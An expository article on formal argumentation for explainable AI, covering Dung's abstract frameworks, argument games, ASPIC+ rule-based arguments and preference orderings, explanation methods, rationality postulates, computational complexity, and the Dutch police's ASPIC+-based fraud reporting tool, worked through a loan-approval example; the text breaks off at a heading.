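# Explaining AI outputs with formal argumentation: Dung's frameworks and ASPIC+

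## Arguments, attacks and acceptance in Dung's frameworks

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that treats a conclusion as the outcome of a dispute. Arguments support claims, some arguments attack others, and a fixed rule determines which arguments are accepted. The field grew out of work on reasoning with incomplete or contradictory information, where a person may draw a conclusion and withdraw it after learning new facts. More recently, researchers have used it to explain the outputs of AI systems.

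Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and a credit officer has to sign it off. The officer can't check the decision from a score of 0.87 alone, and needs to see the reasons for and against approval and how the reasons against it were handled. If one of the reasons is wrong, the officer should also be able to remove it and see whether the approval still stands. This is called contesting, where a person changes or adds arguments and a program recomputes the result.

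Most later work rests on the definition of an argumentation framework in Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung aimed to give a mathematical account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." A framework is a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. It can be drawn as a graph, with arguments as dots and attacks as arrows. The definition leaves out an argument's wording, premises and strength, so the same mathematics covers default rules, logic programs and the problem of matching couples so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners.

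In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin split reasoning from a body of knowledge into three steps: constructing the arguments and attacks, deciding which arguments to accept, and drawing the conclusions. Because it is so abstract, Dung's theory covers only the second step, which cannot detect a false argument or a missing attack. The other steps have to come from other systems, such as ASPIC+, which builds arguments from rules.

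### Which arguments can stand together

In the loan example, argument d supports approval on the grounds that the applicant's income covers the repayments. Argument c attacks d on the grounds that the applicant was out of work in March, so the income figure is unreliable. Argument a, which nothing attacks, attacks c on the grounds that a hospital's payroll file shows the applicant working there full time all through March.

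Most people would accept a, reject c and accept d again. This is called reinstatement, where an attacked argument becomes acceptable again because its attacker is defeated. In *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken (2025) uses the textbook example of a bird named Tweety. The first argument is that Tweety flies because it is a bird. The second attacks the first by claiming that Tweety does not fly because it is a penguin. The third attacks the second by claiming that the penguin sighting was unreliable.

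Dung's definitions turn that intuition into something a program can check. A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member of S attacks any member, including itself. S defends an argument if S attacks every attacker of that argument. S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In the loan example, {a, d} is admissible but {d} is not, because c attacks d and d does not attack c.

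The empty set is always admissible, since someone who asserts nothing has nothing to defend. So admissibility alone is too weak a test, and Dung adds further conditions. Each condition yields a semantics, meaning a rule that decides which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept together. The sets that pass are called extensions. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. Then:

- A complete extension is a conflict-free set S with F(S) = S. It contains everything it defends and nothing else.
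- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible: no bigger admissible set contains it. Every framework has at least one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none.

For a finite framework, a simple loop finds the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing. In the loan example, F(∅) = {a}, because a has no attackers and so needs no defense. Then F({a}) = {a, d}, because a attacks d's only attacker. Applying F again gives {a, d}, so the loop stops. The result sorts the arguments into three groups: a and d are in, c is out because an accepted argument attacks it, and any others would be undecided.

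All four semantics agree in this example. Dung proved that they always agree when there is no endless chain of attacks, which in a finite graph means that no arguments attack each other in a circle. The choice of semantics can matter when there are circles.

A fourth argument, b, comes from the tax office's own file, which also shows the applicant in full-time work in March, but at a school in another city. The two files cannot both be right, so a and b attack each other. Either one, if true, still refutes c, so both attack c, and c still attacks d. Of the sixteen possible sets of these arguments, seven are conflict-free.

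| Set | Admissible | Complete | Preferred | Stable | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | yes | yes | no | no | Defends nothing, because every argument has an attacker |
| {a} | yes | no | no | no | Defends d but leaves it out |
| {b} | yes | no | no | no | Defends d but leaves it out |
| {c} | no | no | no | no | No answer to a or b |
| {d} | no | no | no | no | No answer to c |
| {a, d} | yes | yes | yes | yes | a answers both b and c |
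| {b, d} | yes | yes | yes | yes | b answers both a and c |

Since F(∅) = ∅, the iteration stops immediately. The smallest complete extension is therefore the empty set, and grounded semantics accepts no arguments. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, which differ on the two files but both contain d. Baroni and colleagues use a framework of this same shape to show that the grounded extension can be smaller than the intersection of the preferred extensions. They describe it as a case of "floating" acceptance.

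Oddly, the second official file also shows that the applicant had a job, yet adding it means that the case for the loan is no longer accepted under grounded semantics. One can object that this wastes information, since c is wrong whichever file is right. But at least one official record is false, and perhaps both are, so an auditor might well want the process to stop there. The system's designer has to choose between these approaches, since the mathematics doesn't determine which is better, and the choice affects the explanation as well as the verdict. Someone who accepts d based on the preferred extensions cannot point to a single line of defense for it, only to a or else b. If the bank trusted payroll files over tax files, b's attack on a would fail and the original verdict would return, but a bare Dung framework cannot record such a ranking.

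A different problem with stable semantics is that a stable extension may not exist. If three arguments form a ring in which each attacks the next, no nonempty conflict-free set can defend itself, so the only preferred extension is empty and there is no stable extension. Dung gives a matching example of a love triangle, in which p1 loves p2, p2 loves p3 and p3 loves p1, so no pairing among them lasts. Many logicians at the time took a missing stable extension as a sign of a bug in the knowledge base. Dung answered that the framework describes the triangle correctly and that the problem is in the situation itself.

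### A game for two players

Repeated applications of F would explain little to a credit officer. Modgil and Caminada, in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, describe a game that serves as an equivalent test for grounded semantics. A proponent opens with the argument being tested. An opponent and the proponent then take turns, and each move must attack the one just before it. The opponent may play any attacker, but the proponent may not repeat their own arguments within a line of play. A player with no legal move loses that line, though either player can return to an earlier point and try a different move.

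The proponent has a winning strategy if they can answer every attack the opponent could choose in a way that eventually leaves the opponent with no legal move. For finite frameworks, such a strategy exists exactly when the opening argument belongs to the grounded extension.

In the first version of the loan example, the proponent opens with d, the opponent answers with c, the proponent answers with a, and the opponent has no reply. With the tax file added, the opponent can answer a with b. Only a attacks b, and the proponent has already used it. Answering c with b instead of a also fails, because the opponent then plays a, which only b attacks. The proponent loses both ways because the ban on repetition stops an argument from serving as its own defense.

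The first of those games translates almost word for word into ordinary prose. The income covers the repayments. One entry lists the applicant as out of work in March, but the hospital's payroll file shows a full-time job that month, and nothing on record disputes the payroll file. A reader can see where to challenge this explanation. Modgil and Caminada distinguish identifying an extension from showing how it is established, and only the second gives a user a reason to believe the result. In *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of argument-based explanation, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) note that the trees of moves behind such games often come with proofs that an explanation exists, that it establishes the argument's status, and that every argument in it contributes.

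Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, show that an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when a proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent. But a loss in Modgil and Caminada's game doesn't distinguish an argument attacked by an accepted one from an undecided one, and the difference would matter to a loan applicant. Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, in *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, reverse the roles so that one player tries to show that the argument is defeated and the other tries to show that it is accepted. If neither can force a win, the game is a draw and the argument is undecided, as with d in the four-argument loan example.

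A full strategy can also be long, because it has to cover every possible attack and can repeat the same arguments in many branches. Caminada's *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics* offers a game in which the number of moves grows linearly, whereas earlier games could grow exponentially. Winning this game once is enough to show that the argument is accepted.

Shortening a game can also remove information that an explanation needs. For preferred semantics, Modgil and Caminada change the rules so that the opponent, rather than the proponent, may not repeat arguments, which lets an argument help defend itself. They then consider shortening games by also barring the opponent from playing any argument that the proponent's earlier arguments attack. In the four-argument loan example, the short game runs d, c, a. The proponent correctly wins, because d is in a preferred extension. But the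 tax file never comes up, and the record of play is the same as it was before the tax file arrived. An officer reading it would not learn that two official records contradict each other. Modgil and Caminada remark that efficiency gains often reduce explanatory power, as happens here.

### Why put explanations in this shape

The usual case for using arguments to explain things rests on how people explain things to each other. *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence*, a large 2021 survey by Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos, draws on several findings from Miller's 2019 review of philosophy and psychology. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. They expect a selection of causes rather than the full list. Explaining is also a social activity, in which the listener can answer back. An argument graph has a counterpart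 for each of these findings. Attacks record the reasons for the alternative, a winning strategy picks out a small part of the graph, and a reader can reply by adding an attack.

That match is plausible, but it is an analogy, and in 2021 it had been tested little. Vassiliades and colleagues wrote that argumentation makes a system friendlier and more trustworthy to its users, but three years later Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, called the lack of user studies supporting the presumed benefits a crucial gap. Čyras and colleagues also thought the demand for explanations was probably strongest in machine learning, yet only four of the 24 systems in their main overview were classifiers. The rest included recommenders, planners, schedulers and logic programs.

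### What the graph has to do with the model

A graph can contain good reasoning and still give no information about the AI system whose output it accompanies. Whether it is informative depends on how the graph and the system are connected, and there are three main possibilities.

When the argumentation graph itself computes the output, Čyras and colleagues call the resulting explanations intrinsic. One of their examples is a film recommender, built by Briguez and colleagues, that used no model other than the graph. It did not suggest *Hulk* to a user named Ana because it had constructed an argument for recommending the film and an argument against it, the second attacked the first, and nothing defeated the second.

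The trained model may instead produce the output by its own means, and someone then builds a graph to approximate the model's behaviour. Rago and colleagues describe one component as shadowing the other at a chosen level of detail. For neural networks, the graph is often weighted with numerical strengths and includes supports as well as attacks.

Finally, the graph may justify an output without access to the model. Its builder knows the applicant's details and that the model approved the loan, and assembles arguments for and against approval from elsewhere, such as bank policy or past decisions. Vassiliades and colleagues report a relevant distinction from earlier work on case-based systems, in which transparency means explaining how the system reached its answer and justification means explaining why the answer is a good one.

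Two terms help in judging what each arrangement can claim. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation's own prediction agrees with that of the model it explains. If f is the model, g is the graph's verdict and there are n test cases, then

fidelity = (number of cases x with g(x) = f(x)) / n.

A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output, not just reasons that would support it. Anyone with the model and some test cases can measure fidelity, the agreement between the graph's outputs and the model's, but this agreement doesn't establish what caused the model's outputs. Suppose the bank's model relies on the applicant's postcode while the graph relies on income, and the two go together in most of the test data. The graph will have high fidelity but give a false explanation of the model's decisions.

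Fidelity can be misleading even as a measure of agreement. If the model approves 90 of 100 applicants, a graph that always recommends approval scores 90 percent. Because fidelity is an average, a high score also does not guarantee that the graph agrees with the model on the one application the officer is deciding. Fidelity does not measure accuracy either, since reproducing the model's mistakes raises the score.

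Čyras and colleagues also use the word in a second sense, for a sound and complete mapping between a system and its explanations, which is established by proof rather than by counting. They class nine of their 24 systems as complete, meaning that a graph fully represents a system that does not itself use arguments. Nine more are intrinsic and six are approximate. In one of the complete systems, arguments stand for assignments of jobs to machines, and the graph shows why a schedule is or isn't feasible. The graph explains feasibility exactly, but it doesn't show how a solver found the schedule, because the solver may have used a search procedure that involves no arguments.

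When the graph computes the output, an explanation that follows the computation is faithful to it. This is true only of the steps that the graph computes. Rago and colleagues describe many systems in which a learned component and an argumentation component alternate, each using the other's output. If a neural network supplied the argument that the applicant was out of work in March, the graph can show what followed from that argument but not why the network produced it. An explanation that leaves out moves, like the short game above, can also mislead even when the computation was sound.

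When the graph approximates a trained model, its builder should report the graph's fidelity. A claim of faithfulness needs more support, such as evidence that parts of the graph correspond to parts of the model, or that changing what is decisive in the graph also changes the model's output.

When the graph only justifies the output, its builder can compare the graph's verdict with the model's, but agreement would reveal nothing about how the model works. Such a graph can support the claim that the output is defensible, given these arguments and attacks. That may be what the credit officer wants, since the officer has to decide whether to sign and can contest the reasons on their merits. The graph does not help someone investigating whether the model discriminates. If the model approved the loan because of the postcode, the graph may still contain a sound argument from income and nothing about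 the postcode.

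## ASPIC+: building, attacking and ranking chains of reasons

ASPIC+ is a general system for the steps Dung's theory leaves out. It builds arguments from facts and rules, derives attacks from their contents, and uses a ranking to decide which attacks succeed. The result is an ordinary Dung framework, so Dung's semantics apply to it unchanged.

In *Arguing with incomplete information*, a thesis on decision support for the Dutch police, Odekerken (2024) names four alternatives to ASPIC+ and gives two reasons for choosing ASPIC+ instead. First, it explicitly produces a Dung framework, which three of the four alternatives do not. Second, it allows both rules that always hold and rules that only normally hold. The second kind suits legal reasoning, where most rules have exceptions.

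### Facts, rules and arguments

Parsons and Cohen, in *On the relationship between DeLP and ASPIC+*, give a compact account of the definitions. An ASPIC+ theory has these parts:

- A language L, which contains the statements that arguments can use, and a record of which statements conflict. Usually the conflict runs both ways, as between φ and ¬φ. It can also run one way only, in which case one statement is a "contrary" of the other.
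- A knowledge base K, which consists of axioms and ordinary premises. An argument can attack an ordinary premise but not an axiom.
- Strict rules, written φ1, …, φn → ψ, whose conclusion must hold whenever the premises hold.
- Defeasible rules, written φ1, …, φn ⇒ ψ, whose conclusion normally follows but which new information can overturn.
- A name for each defeasible rule. The name is itself a statement in L, roughly "this rule applies here", so an argument can deny it.
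- A ranking of the defeasible rules and another of the ordinary premises. Either can leave some pairs unordered.

Suppose the bank has a new applicant. There are two axioms: the credit file lists a missed payment, and the applicant has supplied a payslip. The bank has four defeasible rules:

- d1: missed payment ⇒ high risk
- d2: high risk ⇒ refuse
- d3: stable job ⇒ not high risk
- d5: payslip ⇒ stable job

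The bank ranks d5 lowest, then d1, then d3, perhaps because one payslip is weak evidence of a stable job, while a job known to be stable is a very good sign.

The definition of an argument is recursive. Any item in K is an argument for itself. If A1, …, An are arguments and some rule leads from their conclusions to ψ, those arguments and the rule form a new argument for ψ. The smaller arguments inside an argument are its subarguments, and every argument is also a subargument of itself. Here the definition yields six arguments.

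| Argument | How it is built | Conclusion | Last defeasible rule | All defeasible rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | axiom | missed payment | none | none |
| M1 | M0 and d1 | high risk | d1 | d1 |
| M2 | M1 and d2 | refuse | d2 | d1, d2 |
| P0 | axiom | payslip | none | none |
| P1 | P0 and d5 | stable job | d5 | d5 |
| P2 | P1 and d3 | not high risk | d3 | d5, d3 |

### Three ways to attack

An attack in ASPIC+ always aims at something open to doubt. That leaves three targets:

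- A undermines B if A's conclusion conflicts with an ordinary premise of B.
- A rebuts B if A's conclusion conflicts with the conclusion of a subargument of B whose last rule is defeasible.
- A undercuts B if A's conclusion denies that a defeasible rule in B applies.

The standard example of undercutting concerns colour. Objects that look red are normally red. Under a red lamp, though, white objects look red too, so the lamp is a reason to stop inferring that an object is red because it looks red. A rebuttal would need evidence that the object has some other colour, which the lamp does not provide.

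In the loan case, P2 and M1 rebut each other, because P2 concludes "not high risk" and M1 concludes "high risk". P2 also attacks M2, because M2 contains M1. But M2 doesn't attack P2, since "refuse" contradicts nothing in P2. No argument can undermine another here, because both facts are axioms.

The condition on rebuttal is a disputed design choice. If the last step of an argument is strict, nobody can rebut its conclusion, even when the argument rests on an earlier defeasible step. An opponent has to attack that earlier step instead.

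### When an attack becomes a defeat

An undercut always succeeds. A rebuttal or an undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than the subargument it contradicts, but if the conflict runs one way only, the attack succeeds regardless of the ranking. A successful attack is called a defeat, and the Dung framework consists of the arguments and the defeats. In a worked example by Parsons and Cohen, a ranking reduces seven attacks to four defeats, including both undercuts.

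Without a ranking, M1 and P2 would defeat each other. Grounded semantics would then accept neither and would leave the refusal undecided.

The bank has ranked rules, however, not whole arguments, so it needs a way to derive a ranking of arguments from its ranking of rules. Lehtonen, Odekerken and colleagues set out the usual options in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*. The designer makes two choices. One is which rules to compare. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument, or several rules if the argument ends in a strict step that joins several branches. If neither argument has a defeasible rule, it compares their ordinary premises. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and all the ordinary premises. When both rules and premises matter, an argument is weaker only if it is weaker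 on both.

The other choice is how to compare two sets of rules, Γ and Γ′:

- Elitist comparison makes Γ weaker if some rule in Γ ranks below every rule in Γ′.
- Democratic comparison makes Γ weaker if every rule in Γ ranks below some rule in Γ′.

Under last-link, comparing P2 with M1 means comparing d3 with d1. Since d1 ranks below d3, M1 is weaker and its attack on P2 fails. P2's attack on M1 succeeds, which also defeats M2. The grounded extension is {M0, P0, P1, P2}, so the refusal is not justified.

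Under weakest-link with elitist comparison, the sets compared are {d5, d3} and {d1}. The first set contains d5, which ranks below d1, so P2 is now the weaker argument. M1 defeats P2, and nothing defeats M1 or M2. The grounded extension is {M0, M1, M2, P0, P1}, so the refusal stands.

Democratic comparison reverses the result again. P2 would be weaker only if both d5 and d3 ranked below d1, and d3 does not. M1 is weaker, because its only rule ranks below d3. So the same facts, rules and ranking give a refusal under one of these settings and no refusal under the other two. Lehtonen and colleagues show a similar effect in another theory, with 16 arguments. Under last-link, democratic comparison yields seven defeats there and elitist comparison yields none.

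The rank of d2 doesn't affect any of this. P2 attacks M2 where M2 relies on M1, so the comparison is between P2 and M1, neither of which contains d2.

The bank's choice of setting depends on what the ranking means. If the ranking measures how reliable each inference is, elitist weakest-link comparison is attractive, because a conclusion that rests on an unreliable claim about someone's job is itself unreliable, however good the final step. If the ranking records which policy overrides which, last-link makes more sense, because the bank has decided that stable employment outweighs a missed payment, and how well the applicant has proved the employment is a separate question. Even then, last-link gives an argument based on very weak evidence the full strength of the rule applied to that evidence, which a careful bank might not want.

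### An error in the credit file

Now the applicant reports that the credit file contains an error. The bank adds this as an ordinary premise, E0, along with one more rule:

- d4: error in the credit file ⇒ d1 does not apply

Applying d4 to E0 gives an argument E1, which undercuts M1 and therefore also M2. E1 only blocks the step from the entry in the file to the conclusion about risk. The missed payment stays on the file, and E1 doesn't show that the applicant is a good risk. Because undercuts don't depend on the ranking, E1 defeats M1 and M2 under every setting.

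Under last-link, this gives M2 a second defeater, but the refusal was already ruled out. Under elitist weakest-link, it changes the verdict, because M1 was the only argument that defeated P2. With M1 out, P2 is reinstated. The grounded extension is now {M0, P0, P1, P2, E0, E1} in both cases.

| Comparison | Which rebuttal succeeds | Refusal before the error report | Refusal after it |
|---|---|---|---|
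| Last-link | P2 against M1 | rejected | rejected |
| Weakest-link, elitist | M1 against P2 | accepted | rejected |
| Weakest-link, democratic | P2 against M1 | rejected | rejected |

The bank can contest the new argument. Suppose the credit bureau replies that the file has no error, and the bank enters this as another ordinary premise. The two premises undermine each other. If neither outranks the other, both attacks succeed, and grounded semantics with elitist weakest-link comparison leaves the refusal undecided. If the bank ranks the bureau's reply higher, E0 and E1 are rejected and the refusal is accepted again. Under last-link comparison, neither the reply nor its ranking affects the refusal, because P2 defeats it without E1.

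Rejecting the refusal doesn't approve the loan. No rule in the example has "approve" as its conclusion, so the applicant gets at most a finding of "not high risk". A bank that wanted a decision either way would have to write a rule for it.

### From acceptance to explanation

Suppose the applicant asks why the bank no longer considers them high risk. The grounded extension is a poor answer by itself, since it can contain arguments that have nothing to do with the question. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, keep only the arguments that bear on it. If a path of attacks leads from B to A, then B attacks A when the path has an odd number of steps and defends A when the number is even. For an argument A and an extension S they define:

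- Defending(A, S): the members of S that defend A, directly or indirectly.
- NoDefAgainst(A, S): the arguments that attack A, directly or indirectly, and that no member of S attacks.

The explanation of an accepted statement consists of an accepted argument for it and the arguments that defend that argument. The explanation of a rejected statement consists of an argument for it and the attackers that the extension does not defend that argument against. A developer can show whole arguments, only their premises, or only their rules.

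With the error report included, and under elitist weakest-link comparison, the explanation for "not high risk" is P2 paired with {E1}. Reduced to premises, the payslip supports the conclusion, and the error in the credit file defeats the objection based on the missed payment. For the refusal, the pair is M2 and {E1}. The missed payment supported refusing, but the file contains an error and nothing in the record counters the error.

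Real disputes can produce long lists of defenders, so an explainer has to choose among them. Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, define two tests. A set of arguments is sufficient for accepting A if all its members are relevant to A, none of them attack each other, and together they defend A against every attacker. An argument is necessary for accepting A if it is relevant to A and no admissible set contains A without it. In the case just described, E1 is both necessary and sufficient for accepting P2. In the earlier example with two conflicting official files, either file was sufficient to defend the loan, and neither was necessary.

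The test of necessity is different for rejected arguments. An argument is necessary for the rejection of A if deleting it from the graph would lead to A's acceptance. Under elitist weakest-link comparison, E1 is necessary for the rejection of the refusal. Under last-link, P2 and E1 each suffice to reject the refusal, so neither is necessary. A credit officer who disproves the error report therefore restores the refusal under weakest-link comparison, but the refusal stays rejected under last-link.

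A premise can also be necessary when no single argument is. Borg and Bex describe a claim with two attackers that share a premise. Neither attacker is necessary for rejecting the claim, since the other would remain, but the shared premise is. For example, if two objections to a refusal both rested on one letter from an employer, it would make sense to check the letter.

#### Why this rather than that

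In *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, Borg and Bex (2021) describe a method for explaining why one thing (the fact) happened rather than another (the foil). The method returns the reasons for accepting the fact that are also reasons for rejecting the foil.

They illustrate it with a simplified version of a Dutch police application for spotting fraudulent web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and an investigation that finds a suspicious web address normally leads to the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. The first step doesn't apply if the customer has withdrawn the complaint, unless the police know the shop's owner. The second step doesn't apply if the address is in the chamber of commerce's register, unless the shop recently lost its registration.

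If all these facts are present, several preferred extensions exist because the example has no ranking. In one of them, the shop is fraudulent. The full explanation for that conclusion contains two premises: the police know the owner, and the shop recently lost its registration. Someone who asks why the shop is fraudulent rather than covered by the first exception gets only the premise about the owner, while asking about the second exception gives only the premise about the registration.

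Users often leave the foil unstated. Argumentation has an advantage here because the graph already records conflicts, so a program can use the fact's direct attackers or its negation as the foil. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan, Borg and Bex suggest the negation. A medical diagnosis is harder because the foil could be any other disease on the list. The choice of foil affects how much the method helps. If the graph is a single line of argument and counterargument and the foil is the fact's direct attacker, the contrastive answer can be identical to the ordinary one.

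### What the explanation can miss

In the loan example before the error report, the refusal stands under elitist weakest-link comparison. When the applicant asks why, the explanation is M2 paired with the empty set. In terms of premises, this explanation includes only the missed payment, not the payslip.

Borg and Bex prove that an accepted argument has an empty set of defenders exactly when nothing attacks it in the graph. They suggest that an application should add a message in such cases, for example that there are no conflicts and so no defence is needed. Here that message would be false, because the payslip argument did attack the finding of high risk. The attack failed because the bank ranks d5 below d1, so the Dung framework, which contains only successful attacks, leaves it out.

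A contrastive question doesn't recover the missing information. If the applicant asks why they are high risk rather than not high risk, the two lists of reasons have nothing in common, because one is empty, so the method returns both as a pair. The applicant learns that the missed payment counts against "not high risk", but still not that a ranking decided the outcome. Borg and Bex state that their explanations do not depend on preferences, because they start from the framework that ASPIC+ produces. A developer could add the missing information by storing each failed attack with the rules that decided it. For a refused applicant, this record might be the most useful part of the explanation, since the ranking is the thing to dispute.

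Prakken and De Winter have warned more generally that abstract graphs can hide structure that matters. For example, suppose a user contests the finding of high risk by removing M1 from the graph. M2 remains, because a Dung framework doesn't record that M2 contains M1. P2 also becomes acceptable, since M1 was its only defeater. The program would then accept both that the applicant is not high risk and a refusal based solely on high risk. In ASPIC+ the user would instead remove rule d1, which would remove both M1 and M2.

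Relevance has the same problem. Under last-link, the refusal fails because of P2, which depends on P1, the argument that the applicant has a stable job. But P1 attacks nothing, so the graph-based definition makes it irrelevant to the refusal. An explanation that lists premises and rules does better, because it includes the payslip and d5 as parts of P2. It is therefore safer to base both contesting and explaining on the ASPIC+ theory than on the graph derived from it.

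### Do the accepted conclusions fit together?

A set of arguments can be conflict-free and still lead to contradictory conclusions, if the theory fails to turn some contradiction into a defeat. Caminada and Amgoud proposed three conditions, known as rationality postulates, that a sound system should meet. Two more came later from Caminada and others. Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, review all five:

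- Closure: if an extension supports all the premises of a strict rule, it also supports the conclusion.
- Direct consistency: no extension supports both a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction follows by strict rules from the conclusions of an extension.
- Non-interference and crash-resistance: when someone combines two bodies of information about unrelated subjects, neither affects the conclusions drawn from the other.

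An ASPIC+ system can violate the consistency postulates if its designer is careless with strict rules. Suppose a payslip is a defeasible reason to think that someone has a full-time job, and an entry in the benefits register is a stronger defeasible reason to think that the same person is unemployed. The only strict rule is that people with full-time jobs are not unemployed. From the payslip, a program can derive "full-time job" and then "not unemployed". This argument rebuts the one from the register, but it is weaker, so the attack fails. The argument from the register cannot rebut "not unemployed" either, because a strict rule produced that conclusion. No argument defeats another, so the program accepts them all and concludes that the person is both unemployed and not unemployed.

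The remedy is to add the strict rule's transposition, which is the rule that unemployed people don't have full-time jobs. The argument from the register then extends to "no full-time job", which successfully rebuts the defeasible step from the payslip. More generally, for every strict rule φ1, …, φn → ψ, the theory should also contain each rule that replaces one premise φi with ¬ψ and concludes ¬φi. As Cramer and Friese report, Modgil and Prakken showed that ASPIC+ meets the first three postulates if its strict rules are closed under transposition. The loan example has no strict rules, so it meets that condition trivially.

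Non-interference is harder to get. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so if a bank adopted all of classical logic as its strict rules, two conflicting records about one applicant's address could combine into an argument about a different applicant's risk. Heyninck and Straßer showed that ASPIC+ satisfies non-interference, but only without undercuts and with a ranking that orders every pair of rules. A system without undercuts could not represent the error in the credit file the way the loan example does.

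In 2026, Cramer and Friese introduced a variant that allows both rebuttals and undercuts and satisfies all five postulates under a version of preferred semantics. They say it is the first in the ASPIC family to do so without the restriction on rebutting strict conclusions. It also repairs an earlier system by Cramer and Bhadra, whose proof overlooked strict rules with no premises, which could break closure.

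The variant records support as well as attack. When a strict rule combines several arguments into a new one, the graph links the old arguments to the new one. If the new argument fails, one of the old arguments can fail as a result. This happens when the other old arguments are all acceptable and it is no stronger than any of them, since keeping it would violate closure. A rebuttal can also target several subarguments at once.

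The variant needs a complete ranking, in which any two arguments are comparable, and few banks could supply one with confidence. It also complicates explanation, since an argument can now fail with no attacker of its own, just because it supports something that failed. Borg and Bex's account of rejection lists unanswered attackers, so the list could be empty for such an argument. The account would need to cover support links as well.

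A system that satisfies all five postulates can still give bad advice. The postulates concern whether conclusions fit together, and they would hold even if every rule in the bank's theory were wrong.

### What it costs to get an answer

The simplest way to run ASPIC+ is to build all the arguments, work out the defeats, and apply a semantics, but this can produce a very large number of arguments. In a chain of 20 steps where two different rules can supply each step, 40 rules produce 2^20 arguments for the final conclusion, which is more than a million.

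Lehtonen and colleagues avoid building the arguments by working directly with sets of ordinary premises and defeasible rules. Each set stands for all the arguments that one could build from it. This is possible under last-link because a program can decide whether P2 defeats M1 from the last rule of P2 and the rule that P2 contradicts, here d1, without knowing how the rest of M1 was built.

The computation required then depends on the semantics and on whether a user asks if at least one extension supports a statement or if every extension does. The results below are for last-link, with either elitist or democratic comparison.

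| Semantics | Does some extension support it? | Does every extension support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Complete | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the theory's size, which is usually manageable. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, and Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. There is only one grounded extension, so the two questions have the same answer under grounded semantics. What every complete extension supports is also easy to compute, since it is the same as what the grounded extension supports.

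Adding a ranking under last-link does not move any of these problems into a harder complexity class. But Lehtonen and colleagues show that under weakest-link with elitist comparison, even computing the grounded extension is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. So the bank's choice between last-link and weakest-link affects the running time as well as the verdict. Running time shouldn't decide the choice for a small rule base like the one above, but it might for a large one.

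These are worst-case results, and practical programs can often do better. Lehtonen and colleagues also wrote programs that use a general-purpose logic solver for the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems. In their experiments, these programs scaled significantly better than the approach of first translating the theory into a Dung framework.

Another difficulty is that people usually write rules with variables. A bank would write d1 as a single rule for all customers, "if X has missed a payment, X is high risk." Most ASPIC+ programs cannot process such rules, so another program first has to replace the variables with every relevant name. This step is called grounding and is unrelated to grounded semantics. Diller, Gaggl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* that naive grounding can produce exponentially many rules, many of them useless. Their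 prototype uses a database query language to find the substitutions that could matter, and it leaves out rules that cannot affect the result. They tested it in three scenarios and found that it scales.

They also note that this kind of rule-based argumentation lacks benchmarks derived from real problems, and suggest this may be partly because rules with variables are difficult to convert. Until such benchmarks exist, good running times on artificial theories are only weak evidence of how ASPIC+ would perform on a bank's rule book.

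## The Dutch police's fraud reporting tool

Since September 2019, the Dutch police website has had a program based on ASPIC+ for people who want to report online trade fraud. The police call it the *slimme keuzehulp* (smart choice guide). Users answer questions about the purchase, and the program determines whether the facts could amount to fraud under Dutch criminal law and advises them whether to file a report. Typical cases involve fake web shops and second-hand sellers who take the money and send nothing.

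Citizens often don't know which facts matter legally, so reports on the old web form lacked essential information, and police analysts had to contact people again to get it. Many reports also didn't concern a crime. Security Management's *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*, a Dutch trade report on the launch, quotes Gijs van der Linden of the national reporting centre, who put the total at 42,000 reports a year. In about 10,000 of them, an analyst found no criminal offence. Medemblik Actueel, a local news site, quotes him as saying that people who feel swindled have not always been swindled in the criminal sense.

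The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists the tool as "In use" in an entry titled *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, last changed on November 17, 2025. According to the entry, the tool only gives advice. Anyone can ignore the advice and file a report, and the police process every report whatever the tool recommended.

### From a complaint to a list of facts

Odekerken illustrates the process with a fictitious complaint. The complainant wanted a PlayStation and found a seller called "fred fraudster" on eBay. The seller said he lived in Aberdeen, which was far away, so the two agreed that he would send it. Two weeks later nothing had arrived. The complainant doesn't say whether they paid.

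The tool first searches the text with regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular words and phrases. From this complaint it could extract that the buyer has waited and that the product has not arrived. Such patterns can easily fail. For example, the complaint misspells "received", so a pattern with the correct spelling would miss it. The next screen therefore shows the citizen what the tool found and lets them correct it.

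The facts the citizen confirms enter the ASPIC+ theory as axioms, which no argument can attack. The tool therefore treats them as true and cannot argue that the citizen is mistaken or lying. An analyst has to consider that possibility later.

### The rules

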